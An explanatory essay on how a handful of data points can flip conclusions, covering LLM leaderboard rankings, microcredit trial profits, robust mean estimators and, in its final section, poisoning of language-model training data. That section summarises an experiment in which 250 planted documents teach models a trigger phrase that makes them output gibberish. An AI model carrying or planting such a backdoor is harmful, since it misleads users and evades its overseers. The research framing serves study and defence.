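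The direct approach is to refit the scores without every possible group of votes. But 57,477 votes contain 1.65 billion pairs, which would take 52 years at one second per fit, and trying every group of three would take about a million years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed a shortcut called the approximate maximum influence perturbation (AMIP). Applied to the gap between the top two models, it has five steps:

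1. Give every vote n a weight wₙ, where 1 keeps the vote and 0 drops it. At the best fit the weighted pulls cancel, so Σ wₙxₙ(yₙ − pₙ) = 0, where xₙ is the vote's list of inputs.
2. Calculate how fast the scores change with each weight. Differentiating the equation, with all weights at 1, gives V⁻¹xₙ(yₙ − pₙ), where V = Σ pₘ(1 − pₘ)xₘxₘᵀ. This list has one entry per model. The leader's entry minus the runner-up's is ψₙ, the influence of vote n on the gap.
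3. Assume that these rates stay constant all the way down to a weight of 0. This is a first-order expansion: gap(w) ≈ gap + Σ (wₙ − 1)ψₙ. Dropping a vote then subtracts ψₙ from the gap, and the effects of several votes simply add up.
4. Sort the votes by ψₙ and drop those with the largest values until the predicted gap is negative.
5. Refit the scores without these votes and check that the order has really changed.

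For example, suppose model A has beaten model B in 52 of 100 votes. The fitted gap is log(52/48) = 0.080. Each of A's wins has an influence of 0.48/(100 × 0.52 × 0.48) = 0.0192, so the expansion predicts that dropping four of them leaves a gap of 0.003 and dropping five reverses the order. Refitting without five of A's wins confirms the reversal, since A then trails 47 to 48.

Huang and colleagues test a whole group, such as the top five, by comparing each model inside it with each model outside, starting with the closest pairs and stopping at the first reversal. Testing both first place and the top five on about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

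The expansion is used only to select votes, and the final refit is exact, so a reversal in the refit proves that the ranking depends on those votes. If the refit shows no reversal, the ranking may still be fragile, because the expansion may have selected the wrong votes.

### Results on nine datasets

Huang and colleagues tested five sets of human votes and two sets of AI judges' votes. Vision Arena covers questions about images, Webdev Arena covers building web pages, and Search Arena covers models that can search the web. MT-bench is a set of 80 questions written to separate strong models from weak ones. For comparison, the researchers added results from NBA basketball and ATP men's tennis.

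| Dataset | Judge | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.0035% |
| NBA | None | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
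| ATP tennis | None | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and Stripedhyena-nous-7b. Removing these votes lifts it above GPT-4-1106-preview. (Huang and colleagues describe the swap in both directions, but only this one fits the votes they print.) One prompt asked how to make Python classes that others can install, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it rated the losing answer higher both times. The voters may have been careless or may have wanted something shorter, but we can't tell which from the data.

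Lower places can be just as fragile. In Chatbot Arena's human votes, removing three votes swaps the fifth and sixth models, and removing one is enough to change which models are in the top ten or the top twenty. Changing the top three requires removing 29. With the AI judge, changing the top five requires removing nine votes. MT-bench has only six models, so changing its top five means changing which model is last, and this requires removing 110 of the experts' votes (3.28%).

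Neither human nor AI judges give consistently more robust rankings. On Chatbot Arena, rankings from human votes were slightly more sensitive than those from the AI judge's votes for the top 1, 5, 10 and 20, and slightly less sensitive for the top 3. On MT-bench, rankings from the AI judge's votes were more sensitive at every cutoff tested.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because of its careful questions and its 58 expert voters, most of them graduate students. But its six models also include few close rivals, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the questions and voters from the effect of larger gaps between models. The basketball results show that a ranking can be fragile even without poor judging, since 17 of 109,892 games decide which team comes first. Widening the gap also makes the Chatbot Arena ranking sturdier. After Huang and colleagues removed every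 vote that involved the runner-up, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. Without the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, which is still only 0.11% of the original votes.

### Why more votes need not help

Broderick and colleagues explain this sensitivity with three quantities. The signal Δ is the change that would reverse the conclusion, which here is the gap between two scores. The noise s is the root mean square of Nψₙ over all N votes, and dividing it by √N gives a standard error for the gap. The shape T is the sum of the largest influences, up to a share α of the votes, divided by s. The expansion predicts a reversal if

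Δ/s ≤ T

For α = 1%, T is 0.027 if the influences follow a normal distribution, and it can never exceed 0.0995. By comparison, a gap is too small to be statistically significant at the usual level if

Δ/s ≤ 1.96/√N

The right-hand side of the second condition shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate, but T approaches a fixed value. With normally distributed influences, the two limits are equal at about 5,400 votes. In a larger dataset, a gap can be statistically significant and still depend on 1% of the votes, even when the model is correct and the data contain no outliers.

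In the example of A and B, if A keeps winning 52% of the time, its lead is always 4% of the votes, so removing slightly more than 4% reverses it, whether there are 100 votes or ten million. The standard error falls to almost nothing as votes accumulate. More votes can't make a truly small gap robust, but they do help to measure a gap that is still uncertain, and the true gap may turn out to be larger than the first estimate.

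Broderick and colleagues conclude that an analyst in this position needs a different question or different data. Huang and colleagues recommend that ranking sites ask voters how confident they are, filter out prompts that don't distinguish between models, and send specialised prompts to people who can judge the answers. These changes are meant to raise the signal-to-noise ratio, but Huang and colleagues did not test them on a live site.

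### Near-ties and unlikely deletions

One objection is that a reversal after two votes reveals little, because two nearly equal models should change places easily. In a second test relevant to this objection, Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset. The leader stayed first every time in eight of the nine datasets. In the ninth, Chatbot Arena's human votes, it stayed first in 77% of the runs, and in 97% when they removed only 0.1% of the votes.

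These percentages give a rough estimate of how close the top two models were. Removing a random share α of the votes typically shifts the gap between them by about √α standard errors, or 0.1 standard errors for α = 1%. If these shifts are roughly normal and reverse the order in 23% of runs, the gap is about 0.74 times the typical shift, or 0.07 standard errors. The same calculation for the runs with 0.1% removed gives 0.06 standard errors. A bootstrap would therefore put the runner-up first in nearly half of its draws.

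So the objection is right about this pair. The uncertainty in the two scores already shows that the votes don't establish which model is better, and learning that removing two votes changes their order adds little except which votes they are. The other datasets give a better reason to run the check. Randomly deleting 1% of the votes never changed the leader on Vision, Webdev or Search Arena, but deleting 0.25% or less did when Huang and colleagues chose the votes.

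Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks that allow for uncertainty. It computes a bootstrap interval for every score, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Several models can then share first place. Huang and colleagues applied their check to these ranks, counting any change in the group at the top:

- On Chatbot Arena's human votes, removing 29 votes (0.05%) let another model into the top group.
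- On Search Arena, 25 votes were enough, fewer than the 61 needed to change the leader by score. A model can join the top group as soon as the intervals overlap, even if its score is still lower.
- On Webdev Arena, the sole leader had to share first place after the removal of 160 votes (1.5%).
- On MT-bench, changing the top group took 92 of the experts' votes, the same number as for the scores.

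Intervals thus make some rankings more robust, but they also create a new kind of near-tie, in which one model's interval ends close to where another's begins. A model that joins the top group after 25 deletions may have been just outside it before.

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a score would vary with a different set of votes from the same population, whereas the worst-case search checks whether removing a small part of the votes already collected would change a conclusion. The interval may be too narrow if the same visitors vote many times, because their votes form clusters. The search does not require votes to be independent, but it does not estimate how likely the harmful deletion is.

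A second objection is that no real dataset would be missing exactly the votes whose removal changes the ranking most. Broderick and colleagues reply that real data do not go missing at random, since some people refuse to answer and some records get lost or garbled. Conclusions are also applied to people who differ from those in the study. If the result depends on 0.1% of the sample, a slightly different population could reverse it.

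This is a good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't make the worst case likely. A spam filter that removed the two upsets on Chatbot Arena would probably remove many other votes too, and some of those would favour the other model. The worst-case count is therefore best read as the smallest number of removed votes that could change the ranking.

Less contrived changes can also move models in the rankings. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who replaced 10% of the votes with coin flips and found that two models moved by up to five places. Vote-rigging comes closer to the worst case, because an attacker can choose which votes to add.

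### Examples that hide one another

The expansion can miss influential groups because it treats the examples separately. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) looked for such misses in linear regression, where an analyst wants to know whether removing up to 1% of the examples can change the sign of a slope.

In one of their tests, 1,000 ordinary points follow a line of slope −1, and a single outlier at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) pulls the fitted slope to nearly +1. AMIP fails to select the outlier because the point's high leverage leaves it with almost no residual, and the first-order influence omits the correction for leverage.

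Calculating the exact effect of each single deletion solves that problem, but it can still fail when outliers are clustered. In one example, ten outliers lie close together, far from 1,000 ordinary points. Removing all ten changes the slope from 0.52 to −0.99, but removing any one has little effect because the other nine keep the line near them, which statisticians call masking. AMIP and a ranking by exact single deletions both selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points whose removal did not change the slope's sign. Both methods also failed to find a set that reverses the sign in real measurements of gene activity, where removing 172 of 65,539 points (0.26%) is enough.

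Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give an exact formula for the simplest kind of masking. If a regression contains c identical copies of an example, each with leverage h, then

effect of removing all c copies = [c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)] × effect of removing one

The factor is always greater than c, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. They also describe the reverse case, cancellation, in which two examples are each influential but removing both has less effect than removing one.

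Greedy deletion deals with much of this. It removes the single most influential example, refits the model, recalculates every influence, and repeats. A greedy search with exact single deletions never failed in tests by Huang, Burt and colleagues, who could not construct a realistic case in which it did. It took 75 seconds on 75,000 examples with 50 inputs, compared with 0.03 seconds for AMIP. But greedy deletion never restores an example it has removed, so, as Hu and colleagues point out, it fails if the most influential single example does not belong to the most influential set.

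### An exact search for regression

A regression line through the origin is simple enough to show this failure by hand. Its slope is b = Σxy/Σx², and the residual of each point is r = y − bx. Over all points the products xr add up to zero, so if a set S leaves, the products of the remaining points add up to minus the total for S. Refitting the line must bring that sum back to zero, which gives an exact formula:

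b − b₋S = (sum of xr over S) / (sum of x² over the points that remain)

where b₋S is the slope without S. A set can have a large effect because its numerator is large or because it leaves a small denominator. The five points below have a slope of 11/11 = 1.

| Point | x, y | Residual r | xr | x² | Slope without this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.70 |
| B | 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.71 |
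| C | 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.71 |
| D | 1, −2 | −3 | −3 | 1 | 1.30 |
| E | 1, −3 | −4 | −4 | 1 | 1.40 |

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether removing two points can make the slope negative. Greedy deletion first removes A, because that lowers the slope more than removing any other single point, and then removes B (or C, which is identical). The slope falls by (3 + 2)/(11 − 5) = 0.83, to 0.17. AMIP ranks the points by xr and picks the same pair. But removing B and C lowers the slope by (2 + 2)/(11 − 8) = 1.33, to −0.33.

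B and C have joint influence, meaning their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, which is 0.57. They account for 8 of the 11 units of Σx², so without them the other three points determine the slope. The best single point to remove is A, but the best pair to remove does not include A, so no method that adds one point at a time can find both the best single point and the best pair.

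Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, showed how to find the best set of any size k without trying them all. They use a method that Dinkelbach published in 1967 for maximising a ratio. Let η be a guess at the largest possible fall in the slope. By the exact formula, a set S achieves a larger fall only if

sum of (xr + ηx²) over S > η × (sum of x² over all points)

The right-hand side is the same for every set, and the left-hand side is largest for the k points with the highest values of xr + ηx². The algorithm selects those points, calculates the fall they really cause, and uses it as the next guess. For k = 2 it solves the example in three rounds:

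| Guess η | Value for A | Value for B and C | Selected pair | Real fall in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | A and B | 0.83 |
| 0.83 | 3.83 | 5.33 | B and C | 1.33 |
| 1.33 | 4.33 | 7.33 | B and C | 1.33 |

The selection has stopped changing, which proves it is optimal. At η = 1.33, the two highest values equal the right-hand side, so no pair can exceed it.

Konrad and Kuschnig compared the algorithm with a full search on small artificial datasets, more than 10,000 times for each of several designs. The algorithm found the optimum every time. It took less than 0.2 seconds to find the worst 100,000 out of a million points, whereas a full search for the worst 10 out of 100 would take about 200 days, even at a millionth of a second per set.

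The algorithm requires an effect that can be written as this kind of ratio. It also handles the slope for one input in a larger regression, if the analyst first subtracts what the other inputs predict and keeps those adjustments fixed. The Bradley-Terry model can't be reduced to such a ratio, because removing a vote changes the fitted probabilities of the remaining votes. The counts for the ranking sites are therefore upper limits. For Chatbot Arena, refitting the model 57,477 times, leaving out a different vote each time, would show whether one vote is enough. This would take 16 hours at one second per refit. The uncertainty matters more for MT-bench, because Huang and colleagues class its expert ranking as robust to the loss of 1% of the votes, but no one has ruled out that removing some set of 33 votes would change the leader.

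## Heavy-tailed household profits in microcredit trials

Household profits can take extreme values, unlike Chatbot Arena votes, which can only be a win, a loss or a tie, so a few households can determine the average. This happened in seven randomised trials of microcredit, which provides small loans to people with little access to banks. According to *Understanding the Distributional Aspects of Microcredit Expansions* (2020), most of the trials found that more households borrowed, but found little evidence of an effect on the average household. Broderick and colleagues applied their search for influential examples to the profit data. In the largest trial, in Mexico, removing one of 16,561 households changed the estimated effect on profit from a loss to a gain.

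### The trials and the regression

Each trial took place in a different country. Depending on the trial, researchers opened a branch of the lender in randomly chosen communities, combined a new branch with active outreach, or picked borrowers at random from those who had applied. They later measured each household's business profit. Broderick and colleagues fitted the same two-parameter regression to each country:

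profit = β₀ + β × treatment + error

Treatment is 1 for households that the trial assigned to easier credit and 0 for the rest. Least squares sets β₀ to the control group's average profit and β to the difference between the two groups' averages. Profits are in US dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power. Many of the households are clustered in communities, but allowing for this barely changed the standard errors.

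None of the seven original estimates is statistically significant. The table gives the number of households whose removal changes the sign of β, makes it significant with the same sign, or makes it significant with the opposite sign. The number after each arrow is the new β.

| Country | Households | Original β (standard error) | New sign | Significant, same sign | Significant, opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
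| Bosnia | 1,195 | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 → −2.2 | 1 → 43.7 | 40 → −34.9 |
| Ethiopia | 3,110 | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 → −0.05 | 45 → 15.4 | 66 → −8.8 |
| India | 6,800 | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 → −0.5 | 1 → 22.9 | 32 → −16.6 |
| Mexico | 16,561 | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 → 0.4 | 14 → −11.0 | 15 → 7.0 |
| Mongolia | 960 | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 → 0.02 | 2 → −0.44 | 38 → 0.36 |
| Morocco | 5,500 | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 → −0.6 | 2 → 21.7 | 30 → −18.8 |
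| Philippines | 1,110 | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 → −4.0 | 4 → 138.9 | 58 → −122.5 |

(The household numbers outside Mexico are approximate. They follow from the published counts and percentages.)

The changes of sign are not very surprising. Mexico's estimate is only 0.8 standard errors from zero, so the ordinary analysis already leaves its sign uncertain. The last column is more worrying. With less than 0.5% of households removed from each sample, a reader would conclude that microcredit raises profits in Mexico and lowers them in India.

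### One household's share of the variance

Removing the one Mexican household also lowers the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19. The variance of the estimate is the standard error squared, so it falls by 1 − (3.19/5.88)², or about 70%. In Ethiopia, one household accounts for 90% of the variance.

Removing the Mexican outlier changes the difference in average profit between the groups by 4.95 dollars. If each group had about 8,280 households, the outlier's two-week profit was about 4.95 × 8,280 ≈ 41,000 dollars away from its group's average. It was either a treated household with a huge loss or a control household with a huge profit. For comparison, *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2015) put the average profit in the control groups of all seven trials at about 95 dollars.

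The tail index α describes how fast extreme values become rare. In many heavy-tailed distributions, the chance of a value above x is roughly proportional to 1/x^α when x is large. The variance is then finite if α is above 2 and infinite if α is below 2. For example, if α = 1.5, values ten times larger are about 32 times rarer, but their squares are 100 times larger, so they add about three times as much to the variance. Each further tenfold increase in size adds more than the one before, so the total is infinite. If α = 3, each tenfold increase adds a tenth as much as the one before, so the total is finite. If α is below 1, even the mean is infinite or undefined.

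The variance of a sample of profits is always finite, but if the tail index α is below 2, it keeps growing as the sample grows, and the largest profit still accounts for a sizeable share of it. The average then depends on whether the sample includes one of the rare households with extreme profits, and on which group that household was in.

Heavy tails do not fully explain why the results are fragile. Broderick and colleagues repeated the check for spending on temptation goods such as alcohol, chocolate and cigarettes, which varies much less than profit. Removing three households in Morocco or 12 in Mexico still changed the sign of the estimated effect. These effects were also small compared with the noise, as was the gap between the top models on Chatbot Arena.

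### Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator

Suppose that n profits are i.i.d. with mean μ and a finite variance σ². By Chebyshev's inequality, the sample mean lies within

σ/√(nδ)

of μ with probability at least 1 − δ. Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, note that this cannot be improved without further assumptions. To see why, imagine a population in which each household has a chance of about δ/n of an extreme profit, σ√(n/δ) above the average. With probability close to δ, the sample contains one such household, which alone shifts the mean by σ/√(nδ).

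The median-of-means estimator is much less sensitive to such a household. It divides the data at random into k equal blocks, calculates the mean of each block and takes the median of these means. Here are nine invented profits in three blocks:

| Block | Profits | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 10, 70 | 40 |
| 2 | 30, 2,000, 40 | 690 |
| 3 | 20, 60, 100 | 60 |

The median of the block means is 60, while the ordinary mean is 263. Raising the 2,000 to 2,000,000 would greatly increase the mean but leave the estimate at 60. If the 100 in the third block were also 2,000, that block's mean would be 693 and the estimate would rise to 690, because most of the blocks would then contain extreme values.

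The example doesn't show that 60 is closer to the truth. If one household in nine really earns 2,000, the population mean is well above 60. The standard error of the ordinary mean is 217, so the data are compatible with either figure. The advantage of median-of-means is that large errors are rarer over many samples, which follows from a short argument:

1. A block of n/k values has a mean with variance kσ²/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, it misses μ by more than 2σ√(k/n) with probability at most 1/4.
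2. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the blocks do. The blocks are independent, so the probability of this is at most e^(−k/8).
3. Choosing k = 8 log(1/δ) makes this probability δ. The error is then at most σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

Catoni's estimator keeps all the data together and reduces the pull of extreme values. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning Free Catoni Type Joint Robust Estimation*, describe it, the estimate θ solves

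ψ(a(X₁ − θ)) + … + ψ(a(Xₙ − θ)) = 0

One permitted choice is ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, with the mirror image for negative x. Then ψ(1) = 0.92 and ψ(100) = 8.5, so a value 100 times farther away has only about nine times the influence. Another choice stops rising at log 2, much like the capped influence under the Huber loss. The constant a is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n)/σ. A larger a limits extreme values more but adds bias, and this choice of a balances the two effects. In large samples the error is at most about σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n).

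The next table compares the three guarantees in units of σ/√n.

| Chance of a larger error (δ) | Sample mean | Median-of-means | Catoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 14.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 21.0 | 5.4 |

At the usual 95% confidence level, median-of-means has a weaker guarantee than the sample mean. Its guarantee is stronger only at confidence levels above about 99.4%. Both guarantees are for the worst possible distribution, and on roughly normal data the sample mean does about as well as any estimator.

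Both alternatives need i.i.d. data with a finite variance, and the analyst has to choose δ in advance. Catoni's estimator also requires a value for σ, which is hard to estimate when one household supplies most of the variance. Li and colleagues solve this by adding a second equation that estimates the variance along with the mean. Their guarantee requires a finite moment of some order above two, which is slightly stronger than requiring a finite variance. In their simulations, the method did better than the classical Catoni estimator, and the gap widened as the tails became heavier. They also cite a version of Catoni's estimator that allows infinite variance if a moment of some order between one and two is finite.

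### Extreme values and deliberate corruption

The household's 41,000-dollar figure could come from a real business or a data-entry error. The statistical theory for real extreme values assumes i.i.d. data with heavy tails, while the theory for errors assumes that an adversary inspects the data and replaces a share ε of them with arbitrary values.

Cherapanamjeri and Lee proved that an optimal estimator of the mean under adversarial contamination is also optimal under heavy tails, provided that the estimator is deterministic, the contaminated share ε is fixed, and the allowed failure probability δ shrinks exponentially with the sample size n. Their proof starts from an estimator that succeeds with probability 90% despite the adversary. This estimator gives a good answer on most datasets, and on any dataset that differs from one of them in at most a share ε of its examples. With many independent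 draws, nearly every dataset is that close to one of the good ones, so the estimator's probability of failing on uncorrupted data is exponentially small.

Robustness to heavy tails does not guarantee robustness to adversarial contamination. Cherapanamjeri and Lee constructed an estimator that is optimal under heavy tails but fails under adversarial contamination unless an earlier step removes almost all the outliers. An analyst who suspects false records therefore needs a method designed for contamination, which also protects against heavy tails.

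This protection has limited use for measuring a small effect. The error bound includes a term proportional to σ√ε, which does not shrink as the sample grows. In Mexico, the estimated effect was less than 5 dollars. The standard error there implies σ is about 378 dollars, so with ε = 5% this term is about 85 dollars before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant.

### Why the bootstrap fails

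In a bootstrap draw of n households, a given household has a 37% chance of being left out, a 37% chance of appearing once, an 18% chance of appearing twice and an 8% chance of appearing three or more times. If one household dominates the average, the differences between bootstrap averages mainly reflect how often that household was drawn.

In the Ethiopian trial, β is about 0 without the most influential household, and each copy of that household in a bootstrap sample adds about 7.3 dollars. Bootstrap estimates would therefore form separate clumps near 0, 7 and 15 dollars, each with a standard deviation of about 2.5, and would almost never be near −7. But a repeat of the trial could produce an estimate near −7 if an equally extreme household were in the other group.

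This problem fades as the sample grows if the variance is finite, because the largest value's share of the variance shrinks to zero, but it persists if the variance is infinite. If α is between 1 and 2, the error of the mean, suitably scaled, approaches a fixed distribution called a stable distribution. Krishna Athreya proved in 1987 that the bootstrap distribution does not converge to this stable distribution, and it continues to depend on the few largest values in the sample.

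### Subsampling and the tail index

Subsampling draws b of the n households in a sample without replacement, so no household can appear twice in a subsample. Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano showed in 1994 that it works under very weak conditions. Each subsample is a real sample of size b from the population, so the spread of the subsample means shows how much a mean of b values varies. If b is much smaller than n, most subsamples leave out the largest value. The theory requires b to grow with n while b/n shrinks to zero.

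The spread for b values then has to be converted into a spread for n values. With a finite variance, the conversion factor is the usual √(b/n). With α between 1 and 2, it is

(b/n)^(1 − 1/α)

For n = 10,000, b = 100 and α = 1.5, the factor is 0.22. The square-root rule gives 0.10, which would make the interval less than half the correct width. An analyst can avoid choosing α by dividing each subsample's error by that subsample's standard error, because the distribution of this ratio doesn't need to be rescaled. In a trial, the analyst should subsample the treated and control groups separately.

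An analyst should estimate the tail index, α, before choosing between the two methods. Bruce Hill's 1975 estimator uses only the values above a high threshold u. It averages log(x/u) over these values, and the estimate of α is one divided by that average. If u is 100 and the values above it are 125, 200 and 400, the logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 0.77, so the estimate of α is about 1.3.

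Three values are far too few in practice. The standard error is roughly α/√k for k values above the threshold, so an estimate of 1.8 from 100 values has a standard error of 0.18, which is too imprecise to rule out a finite variance. The top 5% of households in Mongolia is only 48 values. Analysts also repeat the estimate with several thresholds, since it is trustworthy only if it stays roughly the same. They estimate α separately for profits and losses because the two tails can differ. If α is clearly above 2, the ordinary bootstrap is valid in large samples. If α is close to 2 or below, subsampling is safer, though a small trial may contain too few extreme values for either method to work well.

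### Trimming or modelling the tail

One response to extreme households is to remove them or give them less weight. Survey answers about profit can be wrong, and a small bias may be worth accepting for a much smaller variance. Trimming also has theoretical support. *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (Ng, Berrett and Yu, 2026) lists the trimmed mean, median-of-means and Catoni's estimator as methods that reach the best possible rate under finite variance. But for the trimmed mean, this result requires the trimmed share to shrink as the sample grows, because always cutting the top 1% of a skewed population leaves a bias that more data can't remove.

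Trimming at a fixed amount also did not make the results of a 2009 study robust. The study estimated how Progresa, a Mexican programme of cash payments to poor families, affected spending by non-poor families in the same villages. The researchers removed households with consumption above 10,000. Broderick and colleagues found that removing three more households made the effect non-significant in each of the two main periods. In one of them, the estimate fell from 22.9 to 16.5.

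The argument against trimming is that large profits may be the most important effect of the loans. Suppose credit turns one household in a thousand into a business earning 20,000 dollars every two weeks and does nothing for the others. Average profit rises by 20 dollars, but an analyst who removes profits above 10,000 dollars finds no effect. Whether that omission matters depends on the question being asked. Broderick and colleagues contrast the trials with farming experiments, where total yield matters regardless of which plants produced it. Average profit can rise because one household became rich while the others stayed poor, and a policymaker may not regard that as a success.

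Meager first combined the seven trials in a hierarchical model, in which each country has its own effect, drawn from a common normal distribution. Imprecise estimates, such as the one from the Philippines, move towards the common average. The estimated average effect on profit was about 7 dollars, and a negative effect remained possible. The model also assumes that profits within a country are normally distributed, but the Mexican outlier is more than 100 standard deviations from the average, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution.

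A later paper, *Aggregating distributional treatment effects* (Meager, 2022), models the tails directly. It divides households into those with a loss, zero profit or a positive profit, and uses separate lognormal distributions for the sizes of losses and profits, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. In the model, microcredit can change the share of households in each group as well as the centre and spread of both tails. Meager found a precisely estimated effect of zero between the 5th and 75th percentiles of profit. The effects in the upper tail were large but uncertain, particularly for households with business experience.

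Meager considers the results for percentiles more reliable than those for averages because of the heavy tails. The lognormal model does not make the average much easier to estimate. If the logarithm of profit has mean m and standard deviation s, average profit is e^(m + s²/2), so raising s from 2.0 to 2.2 increases the average by 52%. A lognormal distribution also always has a finite variance, so choosing it assumes that the variance of profit is finite, which estimating the tail index is meant to test.

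Broderick and colleagues also tested this model, using a faster approximate fit to all of the roughly 35,000 households. Among households with a positive profit, microcredit raised the centre of log profit by 0.078, or about 8%, and the effect was statistically significant. Removing nine households made it non-significant, and removing 74 (0.21%) made it negative. Removing 31 households changed the sign of the effect on the size of losses. This part of the model depends on only 3,493 households, according to *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024).

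The model's estimate of how much the effect on positive profits varies between countries was also fragile. Removing 0.5% of households raised the typical difference between countries about sevenfold. When Broderick and colleagues instead removed the 0.5% that their approximation had selected to shrink this difference, it grew more than fourfold in the refitted model.

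## A few hundred foreign documents in language-model training data

A household with an extreme profit may still belong to the population under study. A language model's training text also includes documents from other processes, such as spam generators, other language models, or people who want to change the model's behavior. These documents are contamination in Huber's sense and make up a share ε of the text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted 250 such documents in training sets of up to 260 billion tokens. They had the intended effect at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest set. Robust statistics usually bounds the harm by the share of foreign data, and by that measure a share this small should hardly matter.

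### Error from a share ε of foreign data

Suppose the ordinary examples are points in d dimensions, normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction, and the aim is to estimate their mean. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give the order of the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee:

d/n + ε²

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second term does not shrink, because two populations whose means differ by about ε can look identical after contamination. For ε = 1%, the remaining error is about 0.01 standard deviations in any number of dimensions.

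Simple methods, such as taking the median of each coordinate separately, do much worse than this limit when d is large. If 1% of the values in a coordinate are extremely high, its median rises by about 0.0127 standard deviations. In 10,000 dimensions, the same error in every coordinate adds up to a distance of 0.0127 × √10,000 = 1.27. The squared error of such methods is too large by a factor proportional to d.

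Removing distant points doesn't solve the problem either. In 10,000 dimensions, an ordinary point lies about 100 standard deviations from the mean, give or take 0.7. Moving 1% of the points by 10 standard deviations in one common direction shifts the mean by 0.1, ten times the unavoidable error. But the typical distance of the moved points only rises to √(10,000 + 100) = 100.5, which is within the ordinary range. If the direction runs equally through all the coordinates, each coordinate of a moved point changes by only 0.1.

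However, the foreign points increase the variance along their common direction. Moving a share ε by a distance D adds ε(1−ε)D² to it, which here is 0.99, so the variance roughly doubles. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) uses this in an algorithm called a filter:

1. Calculate the mean and the covariance matrix of all the points.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance, which is the matrix's top eigenvector.
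3. If that variance is close to the value for clean data, return the mean. Foreign points can't have moved it far without adding variance.
4. Otherwise, measure each point's position along this direction, remove those that lie farther out than clean data would, and start again.

In the example, the filter can easily remove the foreign points because they lie 10 standard deviations out along the direction it finds. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) gives the error of filters as on the order of ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.02 for ε = 1%, and notes that this limit applies to the whole approach. The error does not grow with d if there are enough examples to estimate the covariance.

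To use the filter, one must also know how much clean data vary. This is a serious obstacle for text, because a rare language or a collection of chess games also creates a direction with unusual variance.

### Contaminated batches and unequal sources

Foreign text often comes as a whole website or file, which can make it easier to handle. Ng and colleagues consider batches of n records, where a share ε of the batches is entirely foreign. If the good records have variance σ² and nothing else is known about their tails, the unavoidable error is of order σ√(ε/n), compared with σ√ε when the contamination affects records one by one. With batches of 100, the error is ten times smaller. The mean of 100 good records varies only a tenth as much as a single record, so a foreign batch is hard to detect only if its mean is close to those of the other batches.

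*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple method for data that comes in batches. The method calculates a confidence interval for the mean from each batch and keeps the largest set of batches whose intervals all overlap. It also caps the size of the largest batches so that no single batch can dominate the result.

Sources can also have different contamination rates. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that an analyst who knows these rates at least roughly can set a threshold t and discard every source above it. Up to a constant, the squared error is then at most

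d/N(t) + t²

where N(t) is the number of examples from the remaining sources. Suppose a curated source has 1,000 examples and a contamination rate of 0.1%, while a web crawl has 99,000 examples and a rate of 5%. To estimate one parameter, the curated source alone gives 0.0010 and all the data give 0.0025, so it is better to discard 99% of the examples. With ten parameters the figures are 0.0100 and 0.0026, and the crawl is worth keeping.

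Ng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for batches that differ in size and privacy requirements. The most informative group of batches determines the best possible error, up to logarithmic factors, even if that group is a tiny part of the data.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions and trained each combination with three seeds, which made 72 models. The planted documents linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text, so a model that learned the link would write nonsense after the phrase and normally otherwise.

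To measure success, the researchers had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, once with the trigger at the end and once without it, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text was noticeably degraded. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 planted documents, but the attempt failed with 100.

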